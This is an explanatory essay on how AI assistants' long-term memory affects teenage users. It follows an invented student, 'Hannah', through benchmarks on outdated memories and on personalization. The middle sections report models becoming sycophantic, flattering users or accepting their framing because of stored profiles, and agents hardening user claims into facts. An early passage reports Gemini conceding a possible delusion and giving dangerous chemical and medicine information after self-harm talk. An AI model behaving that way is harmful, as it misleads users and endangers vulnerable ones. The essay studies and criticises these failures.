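Because Google builds no memory of a teenager, Gemini can't treat a 16-year-old who has recovered as if she were still ill, and she doesn't have to find and correct notes she never knew existed. This is a strong argument for Google's approach when a child discloses things without thinking about the next ten years, and the protection doesn't depend on her managing her settings well.

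The loss is easiest to see in tutoring. Suppose Hannah keeps dropping minus signs in algebra. A human tutor would notice by the third week and start checking for it, but Gemini doesn't remember her earlier chats. She can explain the problem each time, but only if she has noticed it herself.

Google could restore much of this without giving teenagers general memory. There is little reason to make a student wait until 18 to save instructions she writes herself, such as "explain one step at a time," because they contain only what she chose to save. A record of her math mistakes could expire at the end of the school year. Software would sometimes fail to keep personal remarks out of that record, so she should be able to read the record herself.

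Distress is the harder case. Suppose she asks Gemini one week how many calories are in an apple, the next week how to stop feeling hungry, and two weeks after that whether missed periods are dangerous. Each question is ordinary for a teenager, but together they suggest an eating disorder. Gemini would need something like OpenAI's short-lived safety notes to connect them.

It is less clear that memory would have helped Gemini. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* describes long test conversations on 13 mental health topics, in which Gemini failed to recognize a series of connected symptoms unless the tester stated them explicitly. In one, Gemini suggested that the user might be having a delusion, then backed down when the tester wrote "theres nothing wrong with me." Gemini also gave out information about dangerous household chemicals and medicines after users had talked about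 hurting themselves earlier in the chat. Common Sense Media attributes this to a memory problem, but it happened within a single conversation, where persistent memory isn't needed. A model that misses warning signs in the current conversation may well miss them in a longer history too. Common Sense Media (2025) rated the risk "High" in its teen assessment, last updated in September 2025, so newer models may do better.

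Google may soon tell parents about some of these conversations. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a notice, found in unreleased code, telling the child that Gemini will alert her parent if it detects chats about hurting herself. Such an alert can work from the current chat, without years of memory. Schenck and AssembleDebug worry that the notice might stop teenagers from confiding in Gemini at all. It might, but secret alerts would be worse, because a teenager who discovered one would have reason to distrust every later assurance.

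Withholding general memory until 18 still looks like the better default, provided Google adds student-written instructions and brief safety notes that expire within weeks. New York's upcoming twelve-hour limit on using what minors say about their health could interfere with the safety notes, and even with Gemini's current use of the last 24 hours of a chat. If a girl wrote at seven in the morning that she was skipping meals again and asked for a diet at nine that evening, Gemini would have to answer without using the first message.

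## Rewriting old memories: ChatGPT's 2026 memory system

Google avoids outdated memories of teenagers by not building any, while OpenAI builds them and tries to keep them current. Since June 2026, OpenAI has relied on a rebuilt version of a background process called dreaming, which reads a user's past chats and rewrites ChatGPT's description of the user. Dreaming updates the description fairly well after a trip has ended, but updating it is harder when a girl has outgrown what she wrote about herself at 13.

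### From a list of facts to a rewritten summary

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. It saved facts during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July," and missed much of what people mentioned in passing.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming. ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past chats without her asking it to remember anything, though at first only on paid accounts. The software developer Simon Willison objected within weeks in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). OpenAI kept the saved memories alongside dreaming, which didn't yet work well enough alone.

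The June 2026 version works alone, replacing the list of separate facts with a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI says it built the new system partly to cope with "multi-year time horizons," which a user who starts at 13 needs it to do. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been, so it could offer them dreaming too. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

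### The Singapore trip and OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's main example is a user who has come home from Singapore and wants takeout. With a stale memory, ChatGPT replies that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's delivery there. The new system suggests restaurants near the user's home in California, because dreaming has changed the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026."

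This works because the note contains a date, so ChatGPT can update it after July without hearing from the user. But if she had canceled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the new note would be false. In Hannah's case, the same step could turn "starts treatment in June" into "had treatment in June" even though she had refused to go.

OpenAI compared the three versions of memory on three tests: recalling facts about the user, following her preferences, and staying current as time passes. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 lists all nine scores in *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026).

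| Success rate | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories plus first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reports the same numbers for seven of the nine, including the 75.1%. It omits the 9.4% for the 2024 system, but a score that low is believable because that system could not update saved memories when circumstances changed.

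The staying-current test uses questions whose right answers change as time passes. The new system still gets a quarter of them wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether days or years pass in the test, or how many of the questions involve a fact with a date attached. If most resemble the takeout request, the score is little evidence of how the system handles a description that became outdated four years ago and never had a date. OpenAI also gives scores only for the paid Plus and Pro plans, and most teenagers probably have the free version.

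### Tests with users who change

Real people's histories are too private to publish, so researchers invent users whose lives change over time. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated 15 months of activity for each of ten people, averaging 1,772 recorded actions per person in 16 apps such as email, shopping and fitness. They divided each profile into attributes (a job or a gym membership), habits (a weekend walk) and preferences (a liking for a certain kind of film). After every three months of simulated activity, they tested whether five memory systems could reconstruct the person's current profile and use it, for example to set suitable search filters.

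Reconstruction got worse as the history grew. Between the first test and the last, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points, depending on the system. Scores for preferences fell most, by 11 to 27 points, because a system usually has to infer them from scattered choices. Practical help was less affected, and four of the five systems improved slightly at it, since a longer history repeats useful facts in more places.

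In a separate test, the researchers measured how well each system adopted a preference that had just changed. A-Mem, which merges new statements into its existing notes, handled 89% of changed preferences correctly after six months but only 39% after fifteen. HippoRAG2, which stores each new statement beside the old one, fell from 88% to 63%. Merging apparently blurs old and new statements together as they accumulate.

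Rewriting memories can also erase facts that are still true. A single email showed that one invented user preferred to learn from technical white papers and webinars. SimpleMem, a system that repeatedly combines related memories, used this preference correctly for the first nine months. By the end it described only "hands-on" learning, because a growing number of records about workshops and cooking had displaced the email.

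This is a bad sign for Hannah, who between 14 and 16 might mention food or her weight in a hundred chats and her recovery in one. A system that favors the most frequent topics would keep memories of her illness and lose the one about her recovery. Xie and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT, and 爱范儿 reports that ChatGPT ranks memories by how recent they are as well as how often the user raises the topic. Ranking by recency would instead favor Hannah's recovery.

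However, for one simulated user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) whose tastes in food shifted over time, a summary written by a language model did better than a plain search of old records, which could not rank outdated ones lower. This result covers only one user and 20 tasks, so the ten users in *DynamicMem* are stronger evidence, but it suggests that how well a system rewrites memories matters more than whether it rewrites them.

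Some changes have to be worked out from a remark about something else. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says he cycles to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. He hasn't mentioned cycling again, but an assistant planning his commute should realize that he can't ride. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios, had experts check them, and hid the two remarks in long chat histories. They asked about each scenario in three ways:

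- directly, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- with the old fact assumed, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- with no hint at all, such as a request for this week's commute plan

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lived, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. When it had to reason from one fact to another, as with the broken leg, those figures fell to 69% and 14%. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between the two kinds of question is worrying because teenagers may keep repeating old beliefs about themselves. If Hannah mentions an A in calculus at 17 and later asks, "Since I'm bad at math, which majors should I avoid?", an assistant with this weakness would list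 the majors without questioning the premise.

Most of the dedicated memory systems scored below 10%. They ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that scored only 8.7% without a memory system, so the low scores mostly reflect the model, but the systems' mistakes are still informative. One system, LightMem, found the newer remark for about three-quarters of the direct questions but ranked the older one first in 88% of cases. When it retrieved an old memory that a new remark contradicted, it marked that memory for updating only 3.3% of the time.

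### How a system can update a memory

The simplest remedy is to put a date on every note. Ordinary memory search compares the wording of a question with the wording of stored notes, so "lives in Ohio" and "lives in Oregon" match a question about Hannah's home equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), which used real facts that had changed over the years, this kind of search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. With dates, a system can prefer the newer note. It can also calculate that Hannah is now 17 if a note saying "is 13" is four years old.

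A system can also check each new statement against its old notes and retire any that the statement contradicts. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that does this when the statement arrives, before the user asks a question that depends on it. It marks old notes as active, outdated or unresolved. It also checks notes on related subjects, so if a user mentions a broken leg, it checks notes about commuting. With the same small model, CUPMEM raised the score from 8.7% to 68%. It applied a change unprompted in only 32% to 43% of cases, and was much better at rejecting false assumptions. The team designed both the prototype and the test, so the results might be worse in an outside trial.

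When a stored fact becomes outdated, an assistant also needs to revisit the notes it derived from that fact. It might store that Hannah has an eating disorder, conclude that it should never give her calorie counts, and then decide to offer her only recipes without nutritional information. Correcting the first note would leave the other two in place. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that traces these connections and marks everything derived from the outdated fact, while keeping the old entries as history. Keeping them seems wise for a health matter, because a girl who writes "I'm fine now" may still be ill.

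Another technique lets unused memories fade. Suppose a note loses half its weight every six months unless the user returns to the subject. After two years without a mention, it has a sixteenth of its original weight and will rarely affect an answer. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls a similar effect "functional forgetting", where the record still exists but ranks so low in searches that it is never retrieved.

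Letting a memory fade works for "plays the flute" but would be dangerous for "allergic to peanuts," which a user may mention once and expect an assistant to remember forever. A memory system therefore needs different rules for different kinds of memory. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) takes this approach, but reports that its score on questions about updated facts fell by 6.4 points on an established memory test. The paper attributes the drop to the test, which still required answers drawn from facts that the system had rightly retired. That may be so, but to a user who wants an old fact back, it will still seem that the assistant has forgotten it.

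An assistant could also keep a memory from fading by bringing it up. If ChatGPT warned Hannah about restricting food every time she asked about running, and she replied each time that she was over it, many of her recent chats would mention her eating disorder. A ranking based on how recently and how often the subject came up would then treat the disorder as current.

The last technique is to store the circumstances in which someone said something. "Wrote at 13, the night after failing a test, that she hated math" is a better note than "Hates math" because a model reading it four years later has reason to doubt that it still applies. *DyadMem* (2026) goes further and sets rules for what should enter long-term memory. Under these rules, a single complaint, a single failure or the word "like" never proves a lasting trait, and one-off emotions are left out by default. A system that followed them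 would probably never have stored "hates math" as a trait. The disadvantage of recording circumstances is that the longer note contains more private information, such as the failed test.

### Facts that expire and descriptions that don't

These techniques do best with facts that have a date, or that the user openly contradicts. Growing up often provides neither.

| Stored note | How it goes out of date | Can a system catch it? |
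|---|---|---|
| "Going to Singapore in July" | The date passes | Usually |
| "Is 13" | Time passes at a known rate | Yes, if the note has a date |
| "Lives in Ohio" | She moves | Usually if she says so, less reliably if she only hints |
| "Plays the flute" | She stops and never mentions it | Only by letting the note fade |
| "Thinks her stepfather ruined the family" | She comes to see it differently | Rarely |
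| "Hates math" | She slowly stops hating it | Rarely |
| "Has an eating disorder" | She recovers | Only if she makes it clear |

A student who stops hating math probably won't tell ChatGPT. She asks for help with a proof, then with a harder one, and after a year the note that she hates math is wrong, though no single message contradicted it. A good model might notice the change if it read the whole year's chats. This is the best argument for dreaming, which reviews many conversations, whereas the 2024 system wrote its notes one conversation at a time. But the evidence is dozens of ordinary homework questions, and the model has to recognize that they show a change in how she feels about math.

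The note about her stepfather is harder to update. She may simply stop writing about him, which could mean that they get along or that they no longer speak. With an illness, misreading silence can do serious harm. Someone may stop mentioning food because she has recovered or because she is hiding a relapse. If dreaming changed "has an eating disorder" to "had an eating disorder" because two years had passed, the new note would be a guess about a medical fact. If it left the note alone, the note might be wrong for the rest of her life.

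Existing benchmarks mostly leave out this kind of change. Xie and colleagues required a cause, such as a season or a new job, for every change in their users' profiles. *HorizonBench* (2026) likewise ties each new preference to a life event, which the assistant has to interpret before the user says what has changed. It bases the rate of change on data from real people followed over time, which makes it more realistic than most benchmarks. But a 15-year-old's views can shift without any event that she would think to report.

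*DynamicMem* also keeps each user's personality and basic background fixed for the whole 15 months. That is reasonable for the paper's example user, a coating consultant in Pittsburgh, but much less so for someone between 13 and 18.

The test in *PreCoMem* (2026) most closely resembles a user growing up. It measures whether a memory system revises its beliefs about a person who changes gradually and gives only sparse, indirect hints, mixed with irrelevant chatter meant to mislead it. Each invented life spans 35 conversations, which Hannah would have in seven weeks at five chats a week.

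So a company can't yet count on software to notice that a child has changed, but it could stop treating her descriptions of herself as lasting facts. ChatGPT could store them with the date and her age, and treat them as history after a year or so unless she repeats them. When an old description would make a real difference, ChatGPT could ask whether it's still true. If Hannah wants help choosing a major, ChatGPT could ask whether she still dislikes math. Answering takes a few seconds and might keep a remark she made at 13 from narrowing her choices at 17. Severe allergies and similar facts would need an exemption. ChatGPT should ask about an eating disorder only when the user requests something risky, such as a strict diet.

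### A summary that users can see only in part

Rewriting makes memory more accurate but harder to check. With the old list, a user could read every saved memory and delete the wrong ones. The new summary page shows only a high-level view. OpenAI says the page may leave out details that are less relevant, come from sources it doesn't display individually, or are "unsuitable for the summary."

OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, but sensitive subjects are likely candidates. If OpenAI leaves them off the page, Hannah's eating disorder could affect answers about food without appearing where she would look for it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that this makes the record harder to audit.

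Rewriting can introduce mistakes too. Many saved memories came from something a user had asked ChatGPT to remember, so Hannah could recognize them. A summary contains a model's conclusions from many chats, and she may not know which chats led to "struggles with confidence." *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that summarizing and resolving conflicts can overwrite earlier records. Because ChatGPT still has the original chats, a later rewrite could fix an error or reintroduce one. OpenAI doesn't say whether a correction Hannah makes at 16 will last after dreaming next reads her chats from age 14.

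A record of changes would help with this. 爱范儿 reports that people who keep the older list can view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories. For the new summary, it mentions only a label showing when it was last updated. The summary seems to need a history more than the list does, because it rewrites itself and the list mostly stays the same.

OpenAI could keep using dreaming but show, for each statement in the summary, when it last changed and which chats led to the change. Hannah could then see whether "has an eating disorder" had become "recovered at 16," and whether ChatGPT based that on something she wrote or only on her not mentioning the disorder. Going back to the list of saved facts would be a poor solution, because the list scored 9.4% on staying current and few 13-year-olds would check a hundred facts for accuracy.

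## Experiments on what memory does to an assistant's answers

An accurate memory can make an assistant's answer worse. Researchers have mostly studied this in the form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They compare a model's answers with and without remembered information about the user. Most have found that memory makes models more agreeable, though the size of the effect varies greatly. But in one experiment, personal information made a model more likely to challenge the person it was advising.

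### How a remark becomes a standing fact

This example is invented, like the rest of Hannah's story. At 14, Hannah freezes during a class presentation and writes to ChatGPT that night, "I'm just not someone who can talk in front of people. How do I get out of the next one?" ChatGPT helps her write to her teacher, and the system saves the note "Not suited to public speaking." Five years later, she is studying biology and asks which careers she should consider.

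She never asked ChatGPT to save the note, which is typical. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved memories from 80 adult ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About half of all the memories contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

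The system has to shorten what the user wrote to make a note, and it usually does so faithfully. Dash and colleagues used a language model to judge the memories, and it rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases of the user's words and 9% as having weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Hannah's note would count as faithful because she did say it, but it leaves out that she was 14 and had just embarrassed herself in front of her class.

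Without those details, the note sounds more certain than she was. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, looked for this effect in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write notes for their own later use. They ran both agents with 16 models on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a scripted user makes a doubtful claim in one chat. The agent then answers three questions in a new chat, where it can read its notes but not the earlier conversation.

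One of these users insists that people should never throw belongings away and should catalog everything using a method called "Sentimental Archiving." The agent saves this as the user's preferred method. In the next chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent's guide tells the client to catalog every item.

In 38.8% of all runs, the agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by presenting an opinion as a settled fact. In 25%, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user.

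Hannah's question about careers resembles a note about what she is suited to, so a search for relevant memories will probably find the note. The model then has to determine how much the note should matter, and models are often bad at this. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, agents' later answers relied on a claim in 68.1% of runs when the agents had saved it and 35.6% when they had not. The agents chose what to save, so the runs with saved claims may have differed in other ways too. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task.

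Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, traced the errors of three memory systems running on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In 61% to 62% of these errors, the system had found the relevant memory but the model used it wrongly, so better search alone would not solve the problem.

In the invented example, ChatGPT suggests laboratory research, data analysis and technical writing. It leaves out teaching, patent law and genetic counseling, all of which involve a lot of talking. Hannah can't object to the omission because she never sees those suggestions. If she replies that lab work sounds good, the system may save that too, and the next answer will be based on two notes instead of one.

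Mao and colleagues found that Hermes-Agent saved claims phrased as personal opinions 23% of the time and OpenClaw only 7%. Both saved claims much more often when the user presented them as a note or a method to reuse. But an opinion repeated over several years is more likely to be saved at least once. If Hannah made the same remark ten times, and each time had an independent 7% chance of being saved, the chance of at least one note would be 52%. If the chance each time were 23%, it would be 93%.

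Overall, newer models rely on the claim much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the rate fell from 70.8% of answers for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But in the newest models from four companies, the rate was still higher with a saved claim (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most of these experiments use invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 38 American college students, who used the study's chatbot in place of their usual assistant for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, about ordinary subjects such as coursework, health, travel and money.

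The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They took the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and chose cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each one so that any student might plausibly have asked about it. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

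Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile that software had distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
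| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that agreement rose in four of the five models. The profile had the largest effect in three of them. The amount of information can't explain this, because the profile is much shorter than two weeks of chats and contains nothing that the chats don't. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the instruction that came with the profile, which told the model to personalize its answer. A model may treat that as an instruction to side with the user.

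Part of the increase in some models apparently came from the length of the history, whatever it contained. When the researchers replaced a student's history with an equally long set of unrelated conversations, agreement still rose by 5 to 15 points in three models.

The students rated how closely two models' explanations of subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own political opinions. Giving the models a student's chats made no overall difference. A model can flatter someone it knows nothing about, but the explanations moved toward a student's political views only when the model could infer those views from the chats.

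### Why a profile matters more than old chats

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a profile from that of past chats more systematically in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their test, PRISK, gives 13 models the same questions with no context, with a profile, with passages from past chats, and with both. The profile lists ten attributes, including age, education, health, emotions and preferences. Some profiles come from real Reddit posts, but all the past chats are synthetic.

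PRISK measures whether a model brings up personal details that have nothing to do with the question, whether it leaves out useful options, and whether it takes the user's side when it should stay neutral or disagree. Averaging the published scores over the 13 models gives these results, where higher is better:

| | No context | Profile only | Past chats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
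| Including options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting the pull toward the user's side | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Profiles did more damage than past chats on all three measures. The design may exaggerate the difference, because software could leave out past chats if it classified a question as not needing them, while the profile was always present in both conditions that used it. Still, the result agrees with what Jain and colleagues found in three of their models.

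The middle row matters most for Hannah's question about careers. Suppose ten careers would suit her. On these averages, a model that knew nothing about her would mention about eight of them, and a model with her profile and past chats would mention four. Wang and colleagues counted only options useful to the particular user, so the model with more information was leaving out useful options. Which options it left out also depended on the user's gender, age and health, and the researchers conclude that tailoring amplified social stereotypes.

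They also reversed the user's preference in some profiles, and the answer reversed too in 94.8% of cases. These questions called for a neutral answer, unlike a request for a restaurant recommendation, where a user would want the answer to follow their preference.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) adds evidence that condensing memories makes the problem worse. The researchers tested several memory systems on 1,700 questions designed to reveal irrelevant, repetitive or sycophantic tailoring. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a plain search of past conversations lowered the score by 26%. Two systems that summarize memories or organize them into a picture of the user lowered it by more than 50%. The researchers also measured attention, which is how heavily a model weighs each part of the text when producing the next word. Adjusted for length, remembered text received more than twice as much attention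 as the user's question.

A likely reason is that a profile records the conclusion without the circumstances. Hannah's full conversation shows that she was a worried ninth grader, which the profile entry "Not suited to public speaking" leaves out.

This result is awkward for ChatGPT because OpenAI has moved from a list of facts to a rewritten summary that resembles these profiles. The summary stays current much better than the list did, according to OpenAI's own scores, but keeping memory current is a separate problem from avoiding sycophancy. None of these teams tested the new summary, and OpenAI may have trained its models to treat it more cautiously than the models in the experiments treated their profiles.

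### How to read a 97% failure rate

The most alarming results come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models short lists of memories, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from an area of life irrelevant to the question. Another 200 cases tested for sycophancy, using memories that recorded a belief or self-image a good answer should not simply endorse. The median model failed 53% of the first set and 97% of the second.

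Ordinary users should see failures far less often than that, because Pulipaka and colleagues built the test with a search program that kept changing the memories and questions until models failed. People then checked that the results were realistic. The researchers also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad, which is reasonable for a safety test but raises the numbers. If separate attempts at a question are independent, a 53% failure rate over three attempts means that between 22% and 53% of individual answers were bad. For sycophancy, the range is 69% to 97%, which is still high.

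The memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers swapped the memories in the wrong-area cases for memories from other cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Sycophancy also fell substantially when they removed the memories.

Memories about education and formative experiences affected answers about health in about 61% of cases, the worst result for any combination of subjects. Young users would often produce this combination, since most of what an assistant has stored about a 15-year-old is likely to concern school. If she asks about headaches, the assistant may attribute them to exams just because exams are in its memory.

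Failure rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the wrong-area cases and 59% of the sycophancy cases, while Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5% and 100%. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering were not reliably better.

### When tailoring helps

Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 further questions that a model can answer well only by using a memory, such as a preference or constraint the user has already mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 4%, but GPT-4o failed 53% and Llama 4 Maverick 59%. GPT-5.2, the safest model in the other tests, failed to make full use of the memories in 23% of these cases. Its caution can hurt a user who has already explained her allergy and expects the assistant to take it into account.

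Tailoring can also make advice more independent of the user's assumptions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented people that included details such as age, job, education and personality. They did not tell the models how to use the descriptions. Another model then compared each tailored answer with an untailored one, so a result of 50% would mean no difference.

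When users asked for personal advice, the tailored answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more in only 27%. It tended to be gentler in tone while questioning the premise more, much as a good school counselor does. Hannah needs this at 19. An assistant that knows she is anxious and new to college could ask whether one bad afternoon in ninth grade should decide what work she considers.

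The effect was reversed in debates, where the model had taken a position and the user said she strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with it. The tailored reply was more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. In a longer test with one model, its position weakened over ten rounds of objections. Knowing who the user was did not speed this up, but objections based on her personal experience did.

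Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role: an adviser uses personal details to work out what is wrong, while a debating partner uses them to get along with the user. This is plausible, but the experiment also changed the subject and format. If they are right, an assistant might give a teenager good advice about a problem with a friend but push back too little when she argues about whether she needs to eat lunch.

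Kelley and Riedl found that tailoring did not change how much blame the models assigned in moral judgments. Jain and colleagues used cases from the same Reddit forum and found large increases in agreement. The teams used different models and measures, but the contents of the profiles probably explain more of the difference in results. Kelley and Riedl drew traits at random, so their profiles contained nothing about how the user saw her own life. Jain and colleagues distilled theirs from real conversations and added an instruction to personalize.

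PRISK's results fit this explanation, since its profiles included preferences and reversing a preference usually reversed the answer. A model can simply repeat a stored opinion, but it has to reason from a trait such as "anxious" to reach an answer. No experiment has directly compared stored traits with stored opinions, but a company deciding what to remember about a 14-year-old could reasonably be more careful with her opinions of herself than with her school subjects.

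The two teams also disagree about the effect of irrelevant text. Kelley and Riedl found that neutral text had no effect, but they tested only one model and used far less text. Jain and colleagues added about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), as much as two weeks of chats, and even then the effect varied by model.

Wang and colleagues found that people did not necessarily rate tailored answers as less useful when the measured risks rose. This is partly reassuring because some of what PRISK counts as a risk is harmless or even welcome, such as a sympathetic sentence in an answer about taxes. But users tend to like agreement, so their ratings don't reliably show whether the advice was good. Shomik Jain told MIT News that "there are many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable."

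### From two weeks to five years

None of these experiments included children. The closest participants in age were Jain and colleagues' college students, who were already adults and chose what to ask a study chatbot. Teenagers may disclose more, or describe themselves in more absolute terms, which would give a memory system worse material. They may also change their minds so often that no single description stays accurate. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

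The experiments also cover short periods. None measured how memory affects answers to real users over more than two weeks, and in Mao and colleagues' tasks the second chat directly follows the first. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror users more strongly over longer periods. That seems likely while the assistant is still learning about someone, but a five-year-old note might lose influence among thousands of newer messages, or rewriting might turn it into a permanent line in the summary.

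The researchers also had to build their own memory systems or use published ones, because companies do not open their consumer apps' memory features to this kind of testing. They scored the models' answers but did not track what anyone did afterward. For example, a student who gets four career suggestions instead of eight may still hear about the others from a professor.

There is evidence for each step by which a remark at 14 could narrow advice at 19, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. A tester could check the last step on a real product in an afternoon by opening two adult accounts, saving "Not suited to public speaking" in one account's memory, and asking both the same question about careers fifty times. Comparing the answers would show how much the saved sentence narrows the advice.

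### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried to reduce bad tailoring by withholding memories, by telling the model to be careful with them, and by changing what the system saves.

| Remedy | Improvement | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model only memories that closely match the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
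| Let another model choose the relevant memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Wrong-area failures fell from 50% to 31%; sycophancy barely changed | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Up to 32 points better when a memory conflicted with evidence | 13 to 21 points worse on requests that needed tailoring |
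| Make the model first consider whether it needs the memory (Wang and colleagues) | Most irrelevant details disappeared; sycophancy improved less | No figures |
| Tell the agent to treat every note as unverified (Mao and colleagues) | Answers relying on the claim fell from 36% to 28% | No figures |
| Tell the agent firmly not to save the claim (Mao and colleagues) | Answers relying on the claim fell from 35% to 29% | No figures |

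The strictest filter in the table nearly eliminated bad tailoring, but only by eliminating almost all tailoring. A company could get the same result more cheaply by turning memory off. Filtering by relevance also can't help much with sycophancy, because the memory that biases an answer is often highly relevant. For example, the memory "Not suited to public speaking" is obviously relevant to a question about careers.

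Asking the model to think first works well for superficial mistakes. With this step, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting the user's side rose only from 15 to 34, compared with almost 100 when it had no context. Wang and colleagues conclude that a profile changes which answers the model considers, so removing the obvious references leaves much of the bias in place. The bias would then be harder for the user to notice, since the answer no longer mentions what it is based on.

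The wording of the instructions given to the model also matters. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several instructions, and the one that best balanced reducing sycophancy with keeping useful tailoring was generated by an automated search using examples of failures. It told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs or preferences as facts. A blunter instruction to ignore memories by default also reduced sycophancy, but it suppressed useful tailoring.

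Users may find this harder to fix in conversation than they expect. Xiang and colleagues followed each answer with "Are you sure?", and overall the answers got worse. Mao and colleagues had the scripted user take back the claim, which lowered the share of later answers relying on it only from 36.3% to 33.6% with Hermes-Agent. Asking the agent to correct the note lowered it to 30.3%. If Hannah joins the debate team at 16 and mentions that she now enjoys speaking, she would do better to ask ChatGPT to change the note than to rely on it to infer that the note is out of date. She should still check the note afterwards, because about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the agents' notes after two rounds of correction.

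For open questions about a young person's future, it might be better to use memory later. The assistant could first list careers for a biology student without looking at its notes, then use them to order the list and explain how each job might suit her. "Teacher" would then appear with a remark about public speaking, which Hannah could dispute, instead of being left out because of it. Models without context included 81% of useful options, so the first list should be fairly complete. None of these teams tried this order, and it would take more computing and a little more time.

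The method would be wrong for questions about food, medicine or self-harm, where a remembered illness or allergy has to limit the answer from the start. For example, an assistant should check Hannah's history before it starts drafting a strict diet. The system therefore has to recognize these questions, and it will sometimes get this wrong. When it can't tell, it should check the health memories first, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than a diet plan for someone who is ill.

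## A 30-day simulation of AI companions for four age groups

The experiments on memory followed real users for two weeks at most, and none included children. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, published June 2026) got around both limits by simulating the users. One language model plays a child, a teenager or a young adult and talks for 30 simulated days with a second model, which acts as the user's AI companion (a chatbot in the role of friend, tutor or confidant). The Shanghai team tested six models as companions: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.5.

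### How the simulation works

The simulated users fall into four age groups: 3 to 6, 7 to 13, 14 to 18, and 19 to 29. The researchers defined 24 risks, one for each age group in each of six areas: the user's sense of what is real, trust in the AI's knowledge, emotional dependence, social life, values, and safe behavior. Under emotional dependence, for example, they scored how the companion handled separation from a small child, intimacy with a teenager, and a young adult's independence.

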